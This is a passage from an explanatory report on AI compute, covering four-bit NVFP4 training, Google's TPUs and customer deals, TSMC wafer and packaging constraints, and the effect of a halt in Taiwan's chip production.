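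Dally updated the figures in a talk for Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The gain is now 5,000-fold over 12 years, including 32-fold from number formats, threefold from the manufacturing process and twofold from putting two dies in one package. Blackwell's four-bit format, NVFP4, raised the number-format gain from 16-fold to 32-fold.

### How NVFP4 stores a number

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. NVFP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, which gives the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The weights and gradients of a network can be thousands of times smaller than these values, so the chip has to store a scale factor with them.

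*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes two levels of scaling. The 16 numbers in each block share an eight-bit scale, chosen so that the largest of them becomes 6. The whole tensor (the matrix or other array that contains the blocks) also has a 32-bit scale, which keeps the block scales within the range eight bits can represent.

If the largest value in a block is 0.90, the block scale is 0.90 ÷ 6 = 0.15, where 6 is the largest permitted value. The chip divides each number in the block by 0.15, rounds to the nearest permitted value, and multiplies by 0.15 when it needs the result.

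| Original | Divided by 0.15 | Stored as | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 4.67 | 4 | 0.60 |
| −0.31 | −2.07 | −2 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The block scale of 0.15 also has to fit into eight bits, and the largest number the eight-bit format can hold is 448. If the largest number in the whole tensor is 1.80, the tensor scale is 1.80 ÷ (6 × 448), or about 0.00067. The chip then stores the block scale as 0.15 ÷ 0.00067 ≈ 224. With one eight-bit scale for every 16 numbers, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number.

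Small blocks limit the damage from outliers because each outlier shares its scale with fewer numbers. If the first number in the table were 9.0 instead of 0.90, the block scale would be 1.5, and the last four numbers would all round to zero.

An older four-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 numbers and restricts block scales to powers of two. It would have to round the scale of 0.15 up to 0.25, which would turn 0.90 into 1.00. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both formats and needed 36% more tokens with MXFP4 to reach the same loss, even though both store each number in four bits.

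### What keeps training stable

When every layer used NVFP4 and ordinary rounding, Nvidia's test models diverged early in training, meaning that the loss rose and did not recover. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds four measures.

Stochastic rounding prevents small rounding errors from all going in the same direction. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.3 into 2, while stochastic rounding turns it into 2 with a probability of 70% and into 3 with a probability of 30%, so the average is still 2.3. Nvidia uses it only for gradients, where a consistent bias would build up over many steps. Using it on weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) made a test model diverge, because it makes each individual rounding less accurate.

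Hadamard transforms spread outliers over their neighbours. A Hadamard matrix contains only +1s and −1s, and after rescaling it acts as a rotation. It turns the list (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which fits a shared scale much better. For two matrices A and B, (AH)(HᵀB) = AB, so the rotation cancels out in the product, except for rounding error. Nvidia applies the transform to 16 numbers at a time, flips some signs at random to break up regular patterns, and uses it only in the multiplication that computes the weight gradients.

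The backward pass reads the weight matrix along a different dimension from the forward pass. If each block of 16 weights in a row had its own scale, the backward pass would group the weights into different blocks and round them differently, so the gradient would be for a slightly different network. Nvidia therefore gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so that both passes round the weights the same way.

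About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16, the usual 16-bit training format. Attention also stays in higher precision, and the optimiser stores a 32-bit master copy of the weights because many updates are too small to change a four-bit number.

These exceptions limit the speed-up. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast, a training step takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.36 of its original time. This is about 2.8 times as fast as 16-bit training, but only about 1.6 times as fast as eight-bit training with the same exceptions. When Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026, it quoted 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for four-bit training and 50 × 10¹⁵ for four-bit inference, compared with roughly 10 × 10¹⁵ for Blackwell. But the 15% of arithmetic left in 16 bits caps the gain over 16-bit training at 6.7-fold, however fast the four-bit units become,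 unless 16-bit arithmetic also speeds up or a better recipe needs fewer exceptions.

### The evidence from long training runs

Nvidia tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and comparing it with the same model trained in eight bits, a format that developers such as DeepSeek already used. The four-bit model's validation loss stayed within 1% of the eight-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the four-bit model scored 62.58% and the eight-bit model 62.62%. The four-bit model was better at school mathematics (92.3% against 89.1% on GSM8K) and worse at programming (56.7% against 59.5% on average), a gap that Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

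Switching the forward pass to 16 bits for the last 18% of the run reduced the loss gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with only about 6% of the total computation done in higher precision. The report covers accuracy but not actual training speed.

Nvidia has since trained larger models this way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run entirely in NVFP4, in which a late switch to eight bits improved the loss but not the benchmark scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token. Its training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × active parameters × tokens rule, a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

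To measure how four-bit training affected the loss, the Ultra team took copies of the model at three points, continued training them in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared their losses with those of the four-bit run. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. A full 16-bit run would be stronger evidence, because it would also reveal any lasting harm from training on trillions of tokens in four bits before the switch.

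Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, came after engineers cut the precision used to sum gradients for the output layer from 32 to 16 bits. Restoring 32-bit precision fixed it. They never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that four-bit arithmetic was not directly responsible. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate immediately and accepted a shorter run.

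Outside Nvidia, the evidence comes from smaller runs. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that Nvidia's recipe left a 0.94% loss gap on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which an added correction for outliers reduced to 0.59%. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Nvidia, an Austrian institute and Red Hat, combined the best parts of several recipes. The largest improvement came from a method in *Quartet II* (2026) that keeps gradients unbiased with less noise than stochastic rounding. After a trillion tokens, the loss gap was just under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

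Even with this improved recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used four bits, with none kept in 16. Agrusa and colleagues also found that weaker recipes often led at first, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

The format itself may be part of the difficulty. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) put all 112 eligible layers of an 8-billion-parameter model in four bits. With NVFP4 and no Hadamard transforms, the loss spiked repeatedly and finished at 2.44. Training was more stable with a wider-range block scale, and the loss finished at 2.31. The two runs also differed in how they updated the scales and added up products, so the wider range may not explain all of the improvement.

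### A cost that the loss does not show

Loss is an average over all tokens, and rare facts make up few of them, so learning these facts more slowly may barely change it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether four-bit training slows the learning of rare facts. Lu and Zhang trained small transformers on invented biographies whose subjects appeared between 1 and 256 times, then asked the models for details such as a person's birth city.

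The NVFP4 model needed 1.32 times as many exposures as the BF16 model to recall facts equally well, though its loss was only 0.5% higher. When the researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the NVFP4 model needed 1.52 times as many, and its loss was 2% higher. Some of the difference in recall comes from rounding during the test itself, since the exposure ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30 when both models ran in 16 bits at that stage.

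Lu and Zhang trace much of the degradation to Adam, the standard optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Rounding noise inflates this estimate, which makes the updates smaller. If the noise is as strong as the gradient's ordinary variation, each exposure moves the weights only 1/√2 as far. Raising the learning rate makes the updates larger but also amplifies the noise, and it did not eliminate the degradation in their tests.

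Their main models had only about 40 million parameters, and they simulated the four-bit arithmetic on a gaming card. If the factor of 1.52 held for large models and a developer compensated with longer training, the 2.8-fold speed-up over 16-bit training would shrink to about 1.8-fold for rare facts. That would still be worthwhile, but a developer who looked only at the loss would overestimate the gain.

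### Diminishing returns

Scaling laws for precision try to predict such costs in advance. The usual law for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

where A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat lower precision as a loss of parameters. A model trained with P bits behaves like a slightly smaller model, with N × f(P) parameters, where f approaches 1 as P grows. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a curve of the same type for weights with very few bits.

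Suppose f(P) = 1 − e^(−P/2.5), a made-up but plausible curve, applied once for the weights and once for the activations. Suppose also that halving the bits doubles the chip's speed, so a developer can train twice as many parameters on the same data in the same time. The effective number of parameters then grows 1.85-fold from 16 to eight bits and 1.38-fold from eight to four. From four to two bits it falls by 5%, because the faster arithmetic no longer makes up for the lost accuracy.

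Researchers disagree about where the turning point lies, and it moves as methods improve. *QuEST* (2025) trained models stably with as little as one bit and found the best trade-off at around four, lower than earlier work had suggested. The number of bits is also too crude a measure, as the 36% difference between the four-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 shows. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the scaling law of Kumar and colleagues fitted poorly at low precision and proposed one that includes block size.

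The revised law also implies that, at low precision, training on more than a certain amount of data makes the model worse. Larger models and smaller blocks raise this limit. Ultra showed no sign of it, since its gap to BF16 was about the same at 5 and at 10 trillion tokens, but a model with 550 billion parameters would be expected to have a high limit. There is little theory to settle the matter. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as mostly empirical and starts with a much simpler, linear model.

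Kumar and colleagues also studied models trained in high precision and compressed afterwards. Compression does more damage to models trained on more data, and eventually additional training data makes the compressed model worse. This is a reason to train a model in the format it will run in, even if training gains little speed.

### After four bits

Going from 32 bits to four took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Asked in Singapore what would follow NVFP4, Dally said that chips could go well below four bits, and that coding can even store symbols in less than one bit on average. He said the next step would be harder than the earlier ones but expected "a bunch of doublings" to remain. Fewer bits per weight would still speed up decode, but two-bit arithmetic is much less certain to speed up the training of a large model, since four-bit training still needs 16-bit layers.

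Dally's other proposals include logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition. In his four-bit example, their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for floating-point numbers. Logarithmic numbers would make the arithmetic more efficient and somewhat more accurate, but the gain would be far less than 16-fold. He also hopes to use more sparsity and move less data, since reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much energy as multiplying it.

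A thousandfold gain in ten years is a doubling every year. By Dally's breakdown, it would have been about 1.5-fold a year without the 16-fold contribution of number formats. Specialised instructions cannot repeat their 12.5-fold contribution, because Dally puts the instruction overhead of current GPUs at about 11%, and removing all of it would add little. That leaves a fivefold gain per decade from the manufacturing process and sparsity, or about 17% a year.

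Nvidia can add more dies to each package, but this uses proportionally more wafers and advanced packaging. The 17% figure is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody finds a new source of growth, and few people in 2012 would have predicted tensor cores or four-bit training. But a forecast that single-chip performance will keep doubling every year depends on inventions of that size that nobody has yet demonstrated.

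## Google's TPU and the dependence on TSMC

If the performance of a single chip stops doubling every year, more of the growth in compute has to come from making more chips. Nvidia sells most of them, but some of its largest customers now also design their own. Google has done so for over a decade with its TPUs, which it uses for its Gemini models and increasingly sells to other developers. TPUs give those developers an alternative to Nvidia but add little to the world's chip supply, because Google and Nvidia both rely on TSMC to make and package their chips.

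### How a TPU differs from a GPU

A GPU contains many small processors that repeatedly fetch numbers, calculate with them and store the results. A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a few large grids called systolic arrays. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, such an array reads data once and passes it through thousands of arithmetic units without going back to memory after each step.

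The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one weight per cell. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the sum from the cell above, and passes the total to the cell below. In a column with the weights 2 and 3 and the inputs 5 and 7, the upper cell passes down 2 × 5 = 10, the lower cell adds 3 × 7 = 21, and 31 comes out at the bottom.

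A grid of 256 × 256 cells performs 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle but takes in only 256 new inputs, so it uses each input 256 times. Nvidia's V100, which multiplies 4 × 4 matrices, uses each number four times.

The drawback is that the grid has a fixed size and only multiplies matrices. A 128 × 128 block of weights fills only a quarter of it and leaves the rest idle, and any other kind of work needs separate hardware. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the hardware that handles this other work in Google's new training chip, the TPU 8t. A vector unit computes softmax and converts number formats while the grid multiplies, and a "SparseCore" looks up scattered entries in large tables. Nvidia faced a similar bottleneck in Blackwell, where computing exponentials did not keep up with the matrix arithmetic.

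Nvidia's GPUs now do most of their neural-network arithmetic in tensor cores, which makes them more like TPUs. A bigger difference is how many chips each design links directly. Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs through switches, and larger clusters join these systems over a slower network. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, connects 9,216 chips. Customers can rent part of a pod, called a slice, and program it as a single machine.

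The chips in a large pod form a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which every row closes into a ring. Each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip has to pass through others. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is half a ring away in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This layout suits the pretraining of dense models, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. A mixture-of-experts model fits it less well, because any chip may have to send a token to an expert on any other.

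Google therefore gave its new inference chip, the TPU 8i, a different network called Boardfly. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group with direct links between all of them, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. Across 1,024 active chips, no message needs more than seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy work.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
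|---|---|---|
| Main use | Pretraining | Inference and reinforcement learning |
| Peak rate in four bits (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| On-chip memory (megabytes) | 128 | 384 |
| Operations per byte at peak | 1,930 | 1,170 |
| Largest directly linked system (chips) | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The 8i's lower ratio of operations to bytes suits decoding. A four-bit weight takes up half a byte, so decoding for one user performs about four operations per byte fetched. The 8i needs about 290 users in a batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the 8t needs about 480.

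In eight-bit arithmetic, an 8t pod would reach about 60 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1.4 times Ironwood's 42.5 × 10¹⁸. Google advertises 121 × 10¹⁸, nearly three times Ironwood's figure, because the 8t is the first TPU with native four-bit arithmetic, which doubles its rate. As with Blackwell, about half of the advertised compute depends on whether developers can train in four bits.

Google announced both chips in April 2026, but its cloud service still listed them as "coming soon" in November. NAND Research, an analyst firm, expects them in late 2027, but Head Topics' *Google Unveils New TPU 8t and TPU 8tx Chips for AI Workloads* reports that the 8t rollout will start in the first quarter of that year. For now, most outside customers have to use Ironwood or older chips.

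### Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's Trainium

Google's most important outside customer is Anthropic. Their October 2025 deal gave Anthropic access to as many as a million TPUs and over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, according to Sina's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced several more gigawatts from 2027. Broadcom, the American chip company that helps Google turn TPU designs into products, put its part of this at about 3.5 gigawatts, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. That would power about 1.8 million of Nvidia's B200s at the illustrative training run's 193 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Tom's Hardware points out that, under the terms in Broadcom's filing, the capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

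Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in late October 2026 OpenAI said it would buy TPUs and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them. The same week, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing tied about $400 billion of its compute commitments to TPUs.

Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports still larger forecasts by the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who expects Google to ship 8–9 million TPUs in 2027, 14–15 million in 2028 and 16–18 million in 2029. He also expects OpenAI to seek about 12 million and Anthropic about 14 million across 2028 and 2029. Meeting that demand would take 79 to 87% of the TPUs shipped in those two years, leaving surprisingly few for Google. Either the two companies want more chips than they will get, or Kuo's totals leave out some of the chips Google will use itself.

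Anthropic's use of TPUs shows that a frontier developer doesn't have to train only on Nvidia hardware. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes that the company trains its Claude models on TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. But few developers have enough engineers to maintain code for three kinds of chip. Google is trying to reduce this work by directly supporting PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use, on TPUs.

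Google helps finance the deals, which makes them weaker evidence that TPUs are the better product. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, to help sell TPUs. Customers may be attracted partly by Google's credit.

Anthropic still uses Nvidia chips too. In May 2026 it took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company's explanation that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and a developer in that position buys whatever capacity it can get. By Tom's Hardware's count,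 Anthropic has signed up for about $800 billion of TPU and GPU capacity.

Trainium is the other large alternative. Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary, designs it for Amazon's own data centres, and TSMC makes it, as it does TPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, with volumes rising 17% a quarter, and projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. The corresponding estimate for TPUs is 441,000, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

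### More designers, one supplier

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. "Advanced" here means TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre processes and their equivalents elsewhere.

No company publishes these shares, so the researchers had to work them out from chip sales. They first estimated how many chips of each type the four companies sold, mostly by dividing revenue by an estimated price. They then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had built but not sold. These include 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which US export restrictions left stranded in April 2025. Two formulas convert chips into wafers:

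logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Yield is the share of products that work. Packaging yield also appears in the first formula because a failed package ruins the dies inside it.

Made-up but plausible numbers can illustrate why the two shares differ so much. Suppose a logic wafer has room for 30 two-die chips and 70% of them work, while a CoWoS wafer has room for 15 packages and 95% of them work. A million chips would then require about 50,000 logic wafers and 70,000 CoWoS wafers. The world's lag-adjusted supply for 2025 was about 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers and about 0.6 million CoWoS wafers, so the million chips would use about 1.5% of the logic supply and nearly 12% of the packaging supply.

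TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them roughly eight weeks before, so Epoch AI compares chips from 2025 with logic wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025. The model draws each uncertain quantity, such as yields, wafer prices and time lags, at random from a plausible range and repeats the calculation many times. Epoch AI publishes the median shares, with an interval that contains 90% of the results.

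*Methodology* gives a fuller account, with slightly different figures of about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic. It uses a logic lag of ten weeks because it counts wafers when TSMC finishes them. Outside estimates mostly agree with it. It puts Google's 2025 use of CoWoS at 81,000 wafers, compared with about 80,000 from one research firm and 96,000 from JP Morgan, whose figure may include chips that Broadcom designs for others. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so all estimates of CoWoS shares depend on analysts' guesses at the total.

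These four companies' high share of CoWoS capacity doesn't prove a shortage, because hardly anyone but AI chip designers needs CoWoS in large amounts, and the four would dominate it even in a glut. The change in their share over time is better evidence. They used 98 to 99% of capacity around the turn of 2025 and 83 to 86% from the second quarter on, after TSMC had expanded. By then, memory was the tighter constraint.

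Logic wafers were also in heavy use, but mostly for phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint because AI companies could outbid these other customers instead of waiting for new factories. They could easily have afforded to, since the four designers spent about $7 billion on logic wafers in 2025, out of $52 billion for all components.

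Nvidia's share of CoWoS supply rose from 53% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, even as Google and Amazon made more chips. When one designer gets more capacity, the others have to wait for TSMC to expand or make do with less. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that TSMC was adjusting its allocations in the third quarter of 2026 and gave Annapurna more 3-nanometre capacity, while Nvidia and Apple still dominated.

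### The move to 3 and 2 nanometres

Logic chip manufacturing capacity is unlikely to remain a loose constraint. Hopper and Blackwell use TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, but Nvidia's Rubin, AMD's MI350 and Google's Ironwood all use 3-nanometre processes. NAND Research lists the TPU 8t and 8i as 2-nanometre chips.

If AI companies used 11% of advanced wafers in 2025, they used about 370,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers that year. If all AI chips had needed 3 nanometres, with dies of the same size, they would have taken about 26% of that output. If the number of AI chips then doubled, they would need about 740,000 wafers, or 34% of what TSMC could make in a year at 180,000 wafers a month.

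TSMC was due to reach that rate in early autumn 2026, months ahead of schedule, according to Money.bg's *TSMC разширява агресивно производството на най-модерните си чипове*, which relays Taiwanese press reports. It also expects 2-nanometre output to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, up from 50,000–60,000 in the first half. Apple is the main early customer for the 2-nanometre process, and its move to that process frees some 3-nanometre capacity for AI. 2-nanometre chips made up 8% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter, up from 3% a quarter earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

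Demand has still grown faster than the expansion. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC may raise prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026 and another 5 to 10% in 2027. As AI uses a larger share of TSMC's most advanced capacity, fewer wafers remain for AI companies to buy away from phone makers, and further growth has to wait for new factories.

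### Packaging capacity and prices

Forecasts of TSMC's packaging capacity for the end of 2026 have mostly risen. An early one from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, was 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) forecast 100,000. In March 2026, Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000. In June, TrendForce (2026) cited an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 from outside packaging companies.

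The most recent reports differ on TSMC's CoWoS capacity, especially for the years ahead. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*, citing Taiwan's *China Times*, gives over 130,000 and 200,000. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) also gives at least 200,000 for 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 but forecasts only 260,000 by the end of 2028. The figures may differ because some are yearly averages and others year-end peaks, or because some include TSMC's partners.

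These differences matter for forecasts of AI compute. The first pair of figures implies 2.1-fold growth in a year, close to TSMC's near-doubling in each of the past three years, according to TrendForce. The slowest path implies only 1.4-fold growth a year. If compute per wafer improved by just 17% a year, the pessimistic rate from the end of the previous section, the total FLOP/s of the chips made each year would grow about 1.65-fold annually at the slower rate and 2.5-fold at the faster rate.

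Kuo's TPU forecast looks ambitious on any of these paths. Shipments of 8–9 million in 2027 would be about five times the annual rate of early 2026, while TSMC's packaging capacity would be only about three times its level at the end of 2025. Google would need a much larger share of CoWoS or a second packaging supplier.

Sources also disagree about whether the shortage is easing. In June, TrendForce reported that the gap between demand and supply would shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. A month later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By autumn, the Taiwanese press was reporting that TSMC planned to raise CoWoS prices by 10 to 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this. Such an increase would suggest that TSMC does not expect the shortage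 to end soon.

The higher prices matter less to buyers than the wait. At 2025 spending levels, a 20% rise in packaging prices and a 15% rise in all logic wafer prices would add about $2.7 billion, or 5%, to the four designers' component costs. That is unlikely to make any of them order fewer chips.

Equipment limits how fast TSMC can respond. Tom's Hardware reports that packaging tools now take about eight months to arrive, up from three to six. TSMC executive Cliff Hou said that by July the company's expected equipment needs had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate. Testing also takes longer with each generation of Nvidia chips. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long.

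Packages are also growing, so wafer counts can be misleading. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans a package for 2028 that is 14 times the maximum area a lithography machine can expose at once. It would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, compared with two dies and eight stacks in Blackwell. Very few of these packages would fit on a wafer, but each would do as much computation as several current ones.

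### One maker of lithography machines

TSMC itself depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for its most important machines. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous type uses 193 nanometres. The older machines can print some of the same patterns by exposing the wafer several times, but this takes longer and produces more defects.

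ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and chip and memory makers compete for them. Epoch AI reports that customers of the memory maker SK Hynix have offered to pay for its EUV machines. Samsung and Intel need the same machines, so a new factory in Texas or Ohio reduces dependence on Taiwan but not on ASML.

If Taiwan stopped producing chips, most new AI chips would disappear from the market within months. A halt in ASML's deliveries would mainly reduce future growth, because existing factories would keep running for as long as they had spare parts and technicians.

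### What could replace Taiwan

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could interrupt Taiwan's output. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and a blockade about 5%.

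These estimates measure different things. The Bloomberg figures include sanctions, lost trade and damage to Taiwan itself, and most of that harm would occur even if AI did not exist. The 2021 study focuses more closely on chips but is badly out of date. It put the yearly revenue of all Taiwan's foundries at about $42 billion, whereas TSMC alone expects $52.3–54.3 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026.

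TSMC's Arizona factories are the closest substitute for those in Taiwan because they use processes for which designers have already prepared their chips. But according to TecnoAndroid, TSMC still does all its advanced packaging in Taiwan and has to fly the Arizona wafers there. During a blockade of Taiwan, the Arizona factories could keep making dies, but nobody could package them into accelerators. TSMC plans to add packaging capacity in Arizona as part of its expansion to 2028, and its second factory there is due to start volume production in the second half of 2027. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will make silicon interposers (the wiring layer under the dies) for CoWoS in the United States from the first half of 2028, but this is only one step of the process.

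Some of the outside companies that now take on packaging work for TSMC would not help in a crisis in Taiwan, because ASE and UMC are Taiwanese and do much of their production on the island. Amkor, an American company with large plants in South Korea, is better placed to help.

Intel offers the most concrete alternative for packaging. Its EMIB-T technology embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package instead of placing the dies on a large interposer. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, and consider the technology well suited to custom chips such as Google's and Amazon's. By the end of 2028, this would be about 13 to 15% of Intel's and TSMC's combined capacity. Intel also makes advanced logic chips in Arizona, though so far mainly for its own processors.

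Samsung has advanced factories in South Korea and is building another in Texas. EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* reports a marked increase in orders for Samsung's 4- and 5-nanometre processes. However, moving a TSMC chip to Samsung or Intel means redesigning and retesting much of it, because each foundry has its own transistors and layout rules. TSMC starts working with customers two to three years in advance, and even a rushed move would probably take more than a year. Only companies that already had a design ready at a second foundry could switch quickly.

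The planned Terafab is a more distant prospect and is unlikely to provide much protection before 2030. Elon Musk proposed the factory in November 2025 to supply his own companies, with an initial output of at least 100,000 wafers a month, more than half of TSMC's current 3-nanometre capacity. Even if construction began now and kept to TSMC's usual schedule, the factory would not reach full output before late 2029. A newcomer would also have to license a manufacturing process or spend years developing one, and wait its turn for ASML's machines.

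### The effect of a 12-month halt

A halt would stop the flow of new chips but leave the existing stock in use. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, and the stock normally grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate in the AI 2027 forecast. Without a halt, it would reach 225 units after a year. If no new chips arrived at all, it would stay at 100, 56% below the expected total.

Some finished chips would already be outside Taiwan. If these covered eight weeks of normal growth, the stock would grow from 100 units to 100 × 2.25^(8/52) ≈ 113. If 5% of chips failed during the year, about 108 units would remain. Retiring old chips would barely reduce the stock, because at this growth rate chips more than five years old make up less than 2% of it, and owners would keep them in use longer anyway.

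If compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and no chips are in transit, a 12-month halt in chip production removes 1 − 1/*g* of the compute expected by the end of that year. That share is 29% at 1.4-fold growth and 71% at the 3.4-fold growth that AI 2027 projects for the leading company. Fast growth makes AI more vulnerable to a halt because most of the compute that developers expect to use next year doesn't exist yet.

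The longer-term loss depends on how production resumes after the halt. In the table's middle column, output returns at once to the level it would have reached without the halt. In the last column, output restarts from where it stopped and grows at the old rate. Neither column accounts for breakdowns.

| Years after the halt begins | No halt | Full recovery after one year | Growth resumes one year late |
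|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 113 | 113 |
| 2 | 506 | 395 | 255 |
| 3 | 1,139 | 1,027 | 574 |

If production fully recovers, the loss of 112 units leaves the stock only 10% below its normal path by the third year. Full recovery is an optimistic assumption, because it requires TSMC to keep installing new equipment during the halt. If growth merely resumes, compute stays at about half of its normal path until the factories catch up. A war that destroyed the factories would be far worse. If replacing them took three years, the stock would still be around 113 units at the end, a tenth of the expected amount, not counting what other countries could make.

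Alternative suppliers would make only a modest difference in the first year. If Intel, Samsung and Arizona could together supply 15% of the missing chips, which seems possible around 2028 but not today, the stock would reach about 130 instead of 113. AI services could continue on the chips already installed. Developers who wanted to do a larger training run would have to train for longer or divert chips from serving users.

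## The high-bandwidth memory shortage

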